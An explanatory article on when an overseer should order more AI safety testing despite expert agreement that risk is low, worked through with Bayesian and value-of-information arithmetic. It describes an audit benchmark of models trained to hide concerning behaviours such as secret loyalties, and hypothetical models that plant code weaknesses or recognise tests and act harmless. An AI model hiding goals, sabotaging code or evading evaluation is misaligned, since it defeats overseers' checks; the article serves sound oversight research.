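# When to demand further AI safety testing although experts agree the risk is low

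## The decision an overseer faces

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for danger before training them further, putting them to work or releasing them. Testers look for harmful things a system can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon, and for harmful things it tends to do, such as deceiving the people in charge of it. No test covers everything, so someone has to decide how much testing is enough. That decision becomes awkward when most experts already think the system is safe but someone still wants more testing.

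In a hypothetical case, a company is ready to release a model that will write and run software for days with little supervision. The company found nothing alarming in its tests, and most of the experts it consulted call the risk low. One reviewer also thinks the model is probably fine but asks for three more weeks of testing. Every test so far ended within an hour, and the reviewer wants to see whether the model slips security weaknesses into code on longer jobs. A safety committee has to decide without knowing whether the model is dangerous. It has the experts' opinions, the test results and an estimate of what three weeks of delay would cost.

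### Who overseers are

An overseer is whoever has the authority or standing to require another test before a company continues training an AI system, uses it or releases it. In the invented case, the overseer is a committee inside the company, and real companies have such bodies. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

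Regulators can be overseers too, though their powers differ from place to place. In the European Union, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, can evaluate a model itself. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do so and request access to the model, including its source code, according to the summary of the European Commission's *Article 92*. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's global turnover or €15 million. The office began by asking for information, sending its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

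American officials rely on promises from AI companies. In September 2026 the White House had a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Three months later six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

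Outside evaluators mostly get their right to examine a company from an agreement with that company. In November 2026 OpenAI signed such agreements with four organisations. One of them, the nonprofit METR, is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and it sets its own priorities within that run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but objected that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. An evaluator in this position can press for another test but cannot compel one outside the agreed scope.

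The request may also come long before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, so outside tests of the final version would come too late to catch them. OpenAI now holds that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

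### What each kind of test examines

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The most common kind measures capability. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in late 2024, describes sets of questions that a program grades and longer tasks in which the model uses software tools, for instance to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer. Such tests are quick and cover a wide range of capabilities. The institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from them alone, because they do not resemble the way people use a model. It therefore also ran uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

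Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. A red-teamer may follow a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or start from a loose goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. Red-teaming examines a model in more depth than an automated test but takes more labour, and the institute's experts usually tried each scenario only once.

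An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour, and auditors can do much of it by talking to the model. An interpretability audit also examines the model's internal workings for signs of hidden goals or knowledge. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often such searches succeed. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess to it. They then had an AI investigator examine each model and name ten suspicions. With ordinary chat, the investigator's list included the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which uses a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, this rose to 58.0%. Tools that read or alter the model's internals helped on some models but did worse overall than the best tool, and one of them, meant to steer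 the model toward honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

Different kinds of test measure different things. A capability evaluation would show the committee whether the model can plant a weakness in code, and a good coding model surely can. The reviewer wants to know whether the model is inclined to do so, and finding that out calls for red-teaming on long jobs and probably an audit.

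That work takes a lot of resources, so the AI Security Institute limited when it was done. The institute began with automated tests that take a few days. If those suggested a relevant jump in capability, it moved to one or two weeks of partly manual testing. It reserved full testing, which can take several weeks, for large jumps or worrying findings. Under that scheme, the reviewer in the invented case would get no further testing, because no earlier test raised a concern. But the institute also listed as an open question how far the quick tests can replace the slow ones, since the quick ones may miss things.

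### Three claims about low risk

When the experts tell the committee that the model is fine, they may be making any of three claims, and people often run them together:

- The risk is low.
- The evidence shows that the risk is low.
- Another test is not worth its cost.

"The risk is low" is a claim about the model. It can be true of a model that nobody has ever tested.

"The evidence shows that the risk is low" is a claim about the tests and the reasoning built on them. It is more open to doubt because evaluators can rarely measure the harm itself, such as a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that evaluators instead measure proxies, such as whether the model gives accurate laboratory protocols or shortens the time a person needs to plan. A proxy can overstate or understate the risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026*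 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The risk from those models may still have been small.

Some recent work addresses the quality of the evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments used in other safety-critical industries. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. An outside reviewer can agree with a company that the risk is low and still find its case for that conclusion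 inadequate, as METR did with one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2026.

"Another test is not worth running" is a claim about what to do, and it follows from neither of the other two claims. An expert may think the existing evidence is poor and still oppose the three-week test because they expect its evidence to be no better. Another may think the existing evidence is fairly good and still support the test, because three weeks is a short delay compared with the harm a mistake could do. So a committee that hears "the risk is low" from nine out of ten experts would still have to ask those nine whether they support the reviewer's request.

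### Ordering a test without halting the system

European law separates a request for more testing from a demand to stop, though the two are easy to confuse. Article 92 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check that its provider is complying with the rules, if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. The office may also evaluate the riskiest class of models to investigate a Union-wide risk, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel. In either case, it does not first have to find that the model is dangerous. The power to act against a model is in Article 93, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. Under that article, the Commission may request that a provider reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern",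 or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Even a bad test result need not lead to a halt. In 2026, OpenAI suspected that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the highest in its framework, so it ran more evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra does meet the threshold, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards for the model's release. Because the company itself took the suspicion seriously, the case is little evidence of how a lone doubter would fare, but it does show that a further test can change how a company releases a model.

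Ordering a test is not entirely separate from ordering a halt. If the committee says that nobody may use the model until the three weeks are over, it has ordered a short halt along with the test. It could instead let a small group of customers start while the reviewer works, or allow the model's release under closer monitoring. The cost of the test depends heavily on which of these the committee chooses.

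### How a result changes a probability

If the committee orders the test, it needs three numbers to revise its opinion based on the result. The prior probability is the probability that someone assigns to a hypothesis before knowing the next test result. The test's sensitivity is the chance that it raises an alarm when the danger is real, and its false-alarm rate is the chance that it raises one when the danger is absent.

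Say the committee gives a probability of 1% to the hypothesis that the model plants weaknesses in code, and the test has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Now imagine 10,000 models about which the committee would have said the same. A hundred of them have the bad tendency, and the test raises an alarm on 60 of those. The other 9,900 are harmless, but the test raises an alarm on 5% of them too, which is 495. That makes 555 alarms, of which 60 are true, or about 10.8%. With *p* for the prior probability, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is:

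P(danger, given an alarm) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.108

After the alarm, the odds are still about eight to one that the model is harmless. But the probability of danger has grown almost elevenfold, and a committee that would accept a 1% risk may not accept one of about 11%. A clean result, meaning the test found no sign of the danger, changes the probability much less. The test would miss 40 of the dangerous models and pass 9,405 of the harmless ones, so the probability of danger after a clean result is 40 in 9,445, or roughly 0.4%.

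The same calculation is quicker in odds. The likelihood ratio of a result is how much more probable that result is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. For an alarm here it is 60% divided by 5%, which is 12. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 12 gives 12 to 99, or 10.8% as before. This method separates the quality of the test from people's prior opinions. If the reviewer had started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the same alarm would raise the odds to 12 to 9, or about 57%. The committee and the reviewer would still disagree, but the alarm would have multiplied the odds each of them started with by 12.

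A sensitivity of 60% is close to the best average that Sheshadri and colleagues got from their investigator, though the investigator did considerably worse on the models they had trained hardest to conceal their behaviour. Their benchmark gives no false-alarm rate, because all 56 models had something to find. The 5% false-alarm rate is therefore an assumption, and interpreting a real alarm would require a measured rate.

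### The argument for a further test

The reviewer's case for the three weeks comes down to five premises:

1. Some result of the test would change the decision.
2. The possible loss is large enough for a small probability to matter.
3. Expert agreement does not already settle the question.
4. The test can tell danger from safety.
5. The gain from the test exceeds its cost.

If all five hold, the overseer should order the test.

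In the invented case, the premise about changing the decision means that an alarm would lead the committee to do something other than release the model as it stands, perhaps hold it back or have a person check its code. The possible loss is the harm that could follow if thousands of customers ran software with planted weaknesses in it. The premise about expert agreement is only that the agreement leaves some doubt that a test could reduce, which does not imply that the experts are wrong. Whether the test can tell danger from safety depends on both its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. A test that raised an alarm on 60% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the committee's estimate would stay at 1% whatever the result.

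Decision theorists call the gain in the last premise the value of information. It is how much learning a test's result before deciding is expected to improve the decision, not counting the test's cost. The size of this gain depends on the other four premises, so someone who doubts one of those will usually doubt the last one too.

A committee member who wants to turn the reviewer down therefore has to say which premise is false. The claim that most experts think the risk is low is relevant to the premise about expert agreement and helps set the prior probability, but it doesn't establish what an alarm would change or how good the test is. The reviewer doesn't need to dispute the experts' estimate, because someone who fully accepts the 1% figure can also accept all five premises.

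## What a further test is worth, and when to stop

The last of the reviewer's five premises is that the three-week test's benefits would outweigh its downsides. To check this, the committee has to put a number on the benefits. Raiffa and Schlaifer set out a method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which was meant to make the theory of utility (how good an outcome is) and subjective probability (how strongly someone believes something) usable for ordinary sampling problems. The committee would calculate the value of information, which is the difference between how well the decision should turn out, on average, if it waits for the result and then chooses the best action, and how well it should turn out if it decides now.

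In 1966 Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, described the ideal case by imagining a clairvoyant who sells true answers. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. The costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the rival bid anything from 0 to 2. Learning the rival bid in advance would double the company's expected profit. Learning its own costs would add only about 4%, because the company could not improve its bid nearly as much. So being very uncertain about something doesn't by itself make it worth finding out.

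*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* gives the terms that health economists now use. The expected value of perfect information is the gain from removing all uncertainty, and the expected value of sample information is the gain from one set of data. No real test can be worth more than perfect information. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide for developers of medical tests, therefore treats the value of perfect information as the most a health system should spend on more research.

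### The committee's sum

In the invented case, suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs 1,000 units (a unit might be a million dollars) and that holding a model back costs 20, whether or not it is dangerous. Holding back a dangerous model avoids the whole 1,000-unit loss. The prior probability that the model is dangerous is still 1%, and the test has the same 60% sensitivity and 5% false-alarm rate.

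Without a test, release has a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so its expected loss is 10. Holding back loses 20, so the committee should release. It should hold back only if the probability of danger rises above 2%, because the expected loss from release would then exceed 20. The experts who favour release are therefore right if no more evidence is coming.

The test divides each of those expected losses into a part that falls in the cases with an alarm and a part that falls in the cases with a clean result:

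| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Hold back | 1.11 | 18.89 | 20 |

Without the test, the expected loss is 10, of which 6 comes from dangerous models that the test would catch and 4 from those it would miss. With the test, the committee does better to hold back after an alarm and release after a clean result. An alarm occurs 5.55% of the time and holding back means a loss of 20, so alarms add 1.11 to the expected loss. Adding the 4 from missed models gives 5.11 instead of 10, so the test is worth 4.89.

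With *L* for the loss, *C* for the cost of holding back, and *p*, *s* and *f* for the prior probability, sensitivity and false-alarm rate, the general formula when release is the default is:

Value = max(0, *spL* − *C*[*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)])

The term *spL* is the loss the committee avoids by catching dangerous models. The subtracted term is what the committee loses by holding back after every alarm, true or false. The value cannot fall below zero because the committee can ignore the result.

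A perfect test would lead the committee to hold back only the dangerous models, for an expected loss of 1% of 20, or 0.2. It would be worth 9.8, and the real test is worth about half that. If the three weeks mean a loss of 1 unit in staff time and delay, the committee should order the test, even though it agrees with the experts that release is the better choice on present evidence. If the loss is 6 units, it should refuse the test, and if the loss is more than 9.8, it should refuse however good the test is.

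### When an alarm would change nothing

Now suppose the experts persuade the committee that the probability is 0.1%. The test's accuracy and the possible loss are unchanged, but an alarm would raise the probability only to about 1.2%. That is below the 2% at which the committee would hold the model back, so it would release the model whatever the result, which makes the test worth nothing.

A more sensitive test would not help. Even if the test caught every dangerous model, the probability that a model is dangerous after an alarm would still be just under 2%, as long as the test also raised an alarm on 5% of harmless models. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% while keeping the original sensitivity would raise that probability to about 11% and make the test worth 0.49.

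The committee could also keep the original test and hold the model back only if two independent tests both raise an alarm. Two tests are independent if, given whether the model is dangerous, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. A harmless model would set off both alarms only once in 400 tries, and the plan is worth 0.30 units before test costs. It costs little more than one test, because the second is run only after a first alarm. Still, at 1 unit per test, neither the better test nor the double alarm would be worth running, since even a perfect test is worth only 0.98 units at this prior.

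### Good's theorem and its limits

The committee could expect to do at least as well by looking at a free result before choosing as by ignoring it, and better unless the same action would be best whatever the result. The British statistician I. J. Good proved this in general in 1967, in a three-page note called "On the Principle of Total Evidence". *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts earlier versions of the argument, including one that Frank Ramsey sketched in an unpublished note and another that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931.

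The committee's table of losses shows why the theorem holds. Deciding before the test means choosing one row and accepting both of its entries. Deciding afterwards means choosing the smaller entry in each column. Someone who chooses column by column can always pick the same row twice, so the extra freedom cannot make things worse. Good worked with benefits instead of losses. If *g*(*j*, *k*) is what action *j* contributes to the expected benefit in the cases where result *k* occurs, then:

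Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*j*, *k*)

The left side is the expected benefit of looking first and the right side is the expected benefit of choosing now.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms spelled out the proof's assumptions. One is that gathering information does not change the situation. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. A red-team exercise could go wrong similarly if it produced an attack method that leaked.

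The proof also assumes that the decision-maker will revise probabilities correctly and then choose the best action. A committee can fail at this by treating every alarm as decisive. At a prior of 0.1%, a committee that held the model back after any alarm from a free test would have an expected loss of 1.41, compared with 1 if it had never run the test.

The third assumption concerns decision theory itself. Evidential decision theory judges an action by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen it. Skyrms applied this to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. A player who follows the theory would refuse a free look inside the box, because after looking they would take the $1,000 as well, whatever the box held, and taking both is evidence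 that the box is empty. Good's theorem therefore fails under evidential decision theory, although it holds under the standard theory, which the committee's calculation uses.

According to Wheeler's description of the standard view, many Bayesians reply that apparent exceptions involve an overlooked drawback of learning. That seems right for the match and the leaked attack, where the committee can count the damage against the test. It fits the committee that overreacts less naturally, because the fault there lies in how the committee responds to the result. The obvious remedy is to agree before the test what the committee would do after an alarm.

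Advice that comes before the choice to investigate can also stop a useful investigation. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, modelled a person who receives advice from an AI system and then chooses how much more evidence to pay for. They judged the advice by the quality of the final decision, leaving out the cost of investigating. Advice never lowers that quality on average if the world can be in only two states, such as "dangerous" and "safe", but it can if there are three. In their example, a patient may have a mild illness, a severe one or a condition that treatment would make worse, and the advice can be convincing enough to stop an investigation that would have improved the choice of treatment. The same mathematics applies to advice from a panel of experts. An overseer considering several different dangers therefore has reason to ask whether the panel's reassurance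 has ended a useful inquiry too early.

### A stopping rule

Suppose the committee orders the test at a cost of 1 and the result is clean. The reviewer asks for another of the same quality. If the tests are independent, each clean result lowers both the probability of danger and the value of the next test:

| Clean results so far | Probability of danger | Value of the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.89 |
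| 1 | 0.42% | 1.49 |
| 2 | 0.18% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0 |

Testing should continue as long as the next test is worth more than it costs. At 1 unit per test, the committee runs a second test but not a third. It then releases the model, which still has a 0.18% probability of being dangerous, so the expected loss is about 1.8 units. That loss exceeds the cost of a test, but another test of this quality would not reduce it enough to justify the cost.

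Looking only one test ahead can mislead, because a result that changes nothing alone may matter as part of a series. But the third test still isn't worth running if the committee allows for one repeat after an alarm, because its value, net of the repeat, is about 0.53, which is less than 1.

If the first test raises an alarm, the probability of danger is 10.8%. One clean rerun would lower it only to 4.9%, and the committee would still hold the model back, so a single rerun is worth nothing on its own. Three clean reruns in a row, however, would lower it to 0.9%. A plan to release the model after three clean reruns, and to hold it back at the next alarm, is worth 8.5 and needs fewer than three tests on average. The committee should therefore be willing to run several more tests to check an alarm, but it should not release the model after a single clean rerun.

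### Tests that share a flaw

These sums depend heavily on the tests being independent. At the other extreme, a rerun that always gave the same result as the first test would be worth nothing.

Most cases probably lie in between. Suppose that a quarter of dangerous models recognise this kind of test and behave just as harmless ones would, while the test catches about 78% of the others. The overall sensitivity is still 60%, so the first test is still worth 4.89. But after a clean result, any remaining danger is more likely to be of the kind that the test can't detect. A rerun is then worth only 0.45, so the committee should stop after one test instead of two. No number of clean reruns would bring the probability of danger below about 0.25%.

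A different kind of test, equally sensitive but without the blind spot, would still be worth 1.49 after the first clean result. So a reviewer who suspects a shared flaw should request a test that could fail in some other way, rather than a repeat.

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) considered where to aim such tests. In their model, tests differ in how severe a danger they can detect, and the most severe danger found is only a lower bound on what a system can do. If the detection rate is a constant *r* over a range of severity *d* units wide, the probability that the tests miss every danger in that range is e^(−*rd*). Weak tests for severe dangers therefore lead to underestimates and late warnings. Bova and his co-authors recommend splitting investment between tests near the highest level of danger found so far and tests for more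 severe dangers. Their model doesn't include the harm a danger would cause, so it can help the committee estimate how sensitive a test is but not what the test is worth.

### Deciding without statistical significance

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test for deciding when to stop. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios of the results as they arrive and stops when the product crosses an upper or a lower limit. The limits depend on the error rates the tester will accept. If the committee accepted a 5% chance of holding back a harmless model and a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous one, the limits would be about 18 and 0.105. Each alarm multiplies the product by 12, and each clean result multiplies it by 0.42. Starting from a product of 1, the committee would hold the model back after two alarms in a row or release it after three clean results in a row.

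The committee's rule uses the same product but allows release after two clean results, because it also accounts for the low prior probability and the price of each test. Wald's limits would be the same whether a model's prior was 10% or 0.1%.

Choosing error rates in advance has a further drawback when people choose them by habit. By convention, scientists in many fields call a result statistically significant if it would occur less than 5% of the time were there nothing to find. Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York, attacked this way of making decisions in his 1999 paper "The irrelevance of inference". *CMA or CEA?* summarises his argument as being that hypothesis testing is arbitrary, and that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit however uncertain the choice. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023) agree in *Decision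 curve analysis* that when a decision cannot wait, one should choose the option with the highest expected utility, whatever the p-value.

The invented case supports Claxton's argument. A harmless model is equally likely to set off an alarm whether the committee's prior is 1% or 0.1%, so a significance test would give the same result in both cases. Yet after an alarm, the committee should hold the model back if its prior was 1% and release it if its prior was 0.1%. The convention also doesn't account for the difference between a loss of 1,000 and a cost of 20.

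Even when expected value favors releasing a model now, further tests may be worthwhile. Claxton's approach, as the University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* describes it, separates the question of whether to approve a treatment on existing evidence from the question of whether more evidence would be worth its cost. A treatment can therefore be the best choice today and still warrant another trial. Later work at York added cases in which approval should wait for the research, for instance because widespread use would make a good trial harder to run or would commit money that nobody could recover. An overseer faces a similar problem if a model's release cannot be undone.

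Public bodies use this method. NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, recommended value-of-information analysis in its 2008 methods guide and again in 2013. The method has been used less often to decide when to stop a study already under way. *Value of information* describes an attempt to do so during a trial of blood-flow treatment in elderly patients. The researchers calculated the value of perfect information partway through, but they justified continuing the trial by its uncertain interim results and the rules of classical statistics. They also cautioned against continuing until costs reach the value of perfect information, even when that value is high, because a real trial removes only part of the uncertainty.

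### Whether anyone can act on the result

So far the committee has always been able to respond to an alarm, but many organisations find it easier to collect findings than to act on them. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied a company whose AI agent interviews job applicants by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one a fortnight. The company changed the live system three times during that period. After the April change, critical failures rose for six weeks before they fell. Zhang and Esposito interpret the rise as a problem that had been found but not yet fixed.

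They concluded that the company was probably shorter on capacity to fix problems than on information about them. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The company may have preferred to bundle its changes into a few releases, and the records show how often engineers changed the code but not how much work was waiting. No entry in the change log cites an evaluation finding. Because every part of the system was evaluated, the study also couldn't measure how much the evaluations improved the agent.

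The theoretical part of the paper is more reliable. Zhang and Esposito prove that an evaluation has no value if the company will make the same repairs whatever the result. Suppose a product has two flaws, one of which causes a loss of 10 and the other a loss of 4, and nobody knows which is which. If the company can fix only one, choosing at random prevents a loss of 7 on average, while a test that identifies the worse flaw lets the company prevent a loss of 10. The test is therefore worth 3. It is worth nothing if the company can fix neither flaw, or if it can fix both for free, since it would then fix both without the test.

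An overseer can therefore also make a test worthwhile by finding a less burdensome response to an alarm. At a prior of 0.1%, the committee's test had no value because holding the model back meant a loss of 20 units. If a person could prevent the harm just as well by reviewing the model's code, at a loss of 5 units, an alarm would justify the review, and the same test would be worth 0.35 units.

Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), in *From More to Better*, come to a similar conclusion from experience. The paper grew out of a meeting of academics and people who run experiments at technology companies, including Netflix, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that every evaluation should have a clear role in a decision, and they advise organisations to ask what evidence from live users would change that decision. They still allow for experiments that companies run purely to learn, with no plan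 to launch what they test. The reviewer could also argue that the three-week test would improve safeguards for the company's next model. That is a legitimate benefit, but the reviewer should say which later decision the test would affect.

A clean result also loses value as a system changes. Zhang and Esposito estimated that after about five weeks without evaluation, the company could no longer tell whether its agent had changed by as much as it did around the April update. The estimate is very loose, ranging from one to 21 weeks, and applies only to that agent. In their model, evaluations should be more frequent if the system changes faster and less frequent if each round costs more. The committee's decision to stop after two clean results therefore covers the model only as it was when tested. If the company later gives the model new tools or customers use it for very different work, the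 calculation has to be redone.

### If the inputs are guesses

A committee member could object that all of this arithmetic rests on invented numbers. Nobody knows whether the probability is 1% or what a disaster would cost. The objection has force, because changing either number tenfold changes the answer:

| Inputs | Without a test | After an alarm | After a clean result | Value of one test | Value of a perfect test |
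|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | Release | Hold back | Release | 4.89 | 9.8 |
| *p* = 0.1% | Release | Release | Release | 0 | 0.98 |
| *p* = 10% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 18 |
| *L* = 100 | Release | Release | Release | 0 | 0.8 |
| *L* = 10,000 | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 19.8 |

The value of a single test falls from 4.89 to zero in every altered row, because its result would no longer change the decision. When *p* or *L* is ten times smaller, the release would go ahead even after an alarm from this test, and when either is ten times larger, one clean result would not be enough to allow it.

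Some conclusions still hold. If either number is ten times smaller, even a perfect test is worth less than 1 unit, so the committee can refuse any test at that price, however good it is. If either is ten times larger, releasing the model untested is a mistake, as it was under the original assumptions. The committee should then hold the model back unless it gets three clean results in a row, which would justify release. Trying for those results is worth between 9 and 11 units and takes fewer than three tests on average. Because the committee can always hold the model back at a cost of 20 units, no test can be worth more than that, however large the possible disaster.

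A member who calls the 1% a guess has to say whether the true figure is likely to be higher or lower. If it could well be 10%, the uncertainty is no reason to release the model now. Only a figure much lower than 1% would support refusing the test.

The estimates of the test's quality matter less here. With the original *p* and *L*, the test is worth 1.95 if its sensitivity is halved to 30%, and 1.92 if its false-alarm rate is raised to 20%. Both values exceed its cost of 1, but the test would be worthless if both estimates were off by these amounts.

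When an input is unknown, it often helps to calculate what value would justify the decision. Zhang and Esposito could not measure what the evaluation programme had achieved, so they asked how much it would need to have achieved to cover its cost. Reviewers' pay came to $7,806 a month. If complaints about interviews had grown as fast as complaints about technical issues since May, the company would have received an estimated 428 more of them in September. If each complaint cost the company $100, the programme would cover its cost by preventing about 18% of those 428 complaints. Managers can debate whether it did so more usefully than they can debate an exact rate of return.

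The reviewer's committee can do the same. With the other inputs as assumed, one test at a cost of 1 is worth buying at any prior between about 0.34% and 4.4%, so the members don't have to agree whether the probability is 1% or 3%. To reject the test as not worth its cost, they would have to be confident that the probability is below about one in 300.

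## Why a low probability can still justify testing

The limit of one in 300 applies only to a possible loss of 1,000 units. If the loss could be larger, the committee should be willing to test at a lower probability, and some of the harms people fear from AI are much larger.

### The threshold for holding back

Release has an expected loss of *pL*, the probability of danger times the loss, and holding back costs *C*. Holding back is therefore the better choice when *pL* > *C*, or:

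*p* > *C*/*L*

The committee's 2% is this ratio. A test becomes worthwhile at a lower probability. If *k* is the price of the test, and *s* and *f* are still its sensitivity and false-alarm rate, then as long as release is the default the test is worth buying when:

*p* > (*k* + *fC*) / (*sL* − (*s* − *f*)*C*)

For the committee's test, at a price of 1 unit, the two thresholds fall together as the possible loss grows:

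| Possible loss | Hold back without a test above | Order the test above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 50 | about 1 in 295 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 500 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | about 1 in 300,000 |

In every row, the probability threshold for testing is about a sixth of the threshold for holding back. When the probability falls between the two, an expert who prefers release to a ban and a reviewer who wants a test first can both be right.

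In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) uses the title as a slogan for the principle that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows an illustration from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The ratio *C*/*L* explains both practices. The doctor's threshold is low because treating a healthy patient is a minor mistake compared with missing a heart attack. Convicting an innocent person is a grave harm, so the court's threshold is high.

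Price also suggests using commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. This threshold is hard to defend because it leaves out the downsides of holding the AI back. The slogan leaves them out too. It shows which way the threshold should move, but the committee needs both *C* and *L* to know where the threshold is.

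### When nobody can undo the choice

Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution, and it can matter even when the possible loss is moderate. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a paper by the French economist Claude Henry independently showed this in 1974. Both identified what economists call quasi-option value, the extra value of waiting that comes from being able to use information that arrives in the meantime.

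Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple derivation. A planner can develop a piece of land now or preserve it and decide again later. Development is permanent, and the planner learns how much the land is worth in each use before the later decision.

Suppose the development is a dam that would yield 1 unit in the first period and 10 in the second. The valley it would flood yields nothing in the first period and is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16 in the second. Building now yields 11. A planner who works only with averages values the valley at 8, expects to build the dam later, and so values waiting at 10 and builds now. But a planner who waits and learns the valley's value can build if it is 0 and preserve the valley if it is 16, which yields 13 on average. Waiting is therefore better than building now, and the quasi-option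 value is 3, the difference between 13 and 10.

If *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the second-period benefits of preserving and of developing, and E stands for the average over what the planner might learn, then:

Quasi-option value = E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁]) ≥ 0

This is the same inequality that underlies Good's theorem, applied to information that is useful only to someone who has not yet built. As Fisher stresses, the value depends both on learning something and on being free to wait. If the planner would learn nothing, waiting would only lose the dam's first unit. If removing the dam cost nothing, the planner could build at once, collect that unit and still choose freely later.

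Building now can be better than waiting even when the quasi-option value is positive. If the dam yielded 4 units in the first period instead of 1, building now would yield 14, more than waiting would. The result is also less secure when the planner can choose any amount of development instead of all or nothing.

How much an AI company gains by testing before release depends heavily on the form of release. A company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it, though it cannot reverse harm already done. Once a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, it cannot retrieve the copies. With the committee's original figures, testing before release reduces the expected loss from 10 units to 5.11. If the company instead released the model while testing it, and a recall after an alarm prevented only half of the harm, the expected loss would be 8.11. The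 committee can weigh this difference of 3 units against the losses from a three-week delay. If a recall could prevent all the harm, the delay would bring no benefit.

Wider use can reveal information about a technology's risks, which complicates the case for waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast a society should adopt a technology such as generative AI when it can learn about the risks over time. In the model, gradual adoption is best, and faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and proportional to its productivity.

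### When the estimate may be wrong

So far the committee has taken the experts' probability at face value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is a mistake when the probability is very low. An expert who calculates a risk of one in a million has shown only that the risk is one in a million if the argument behind the calculation is sound. With *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound, the full probability is:

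P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

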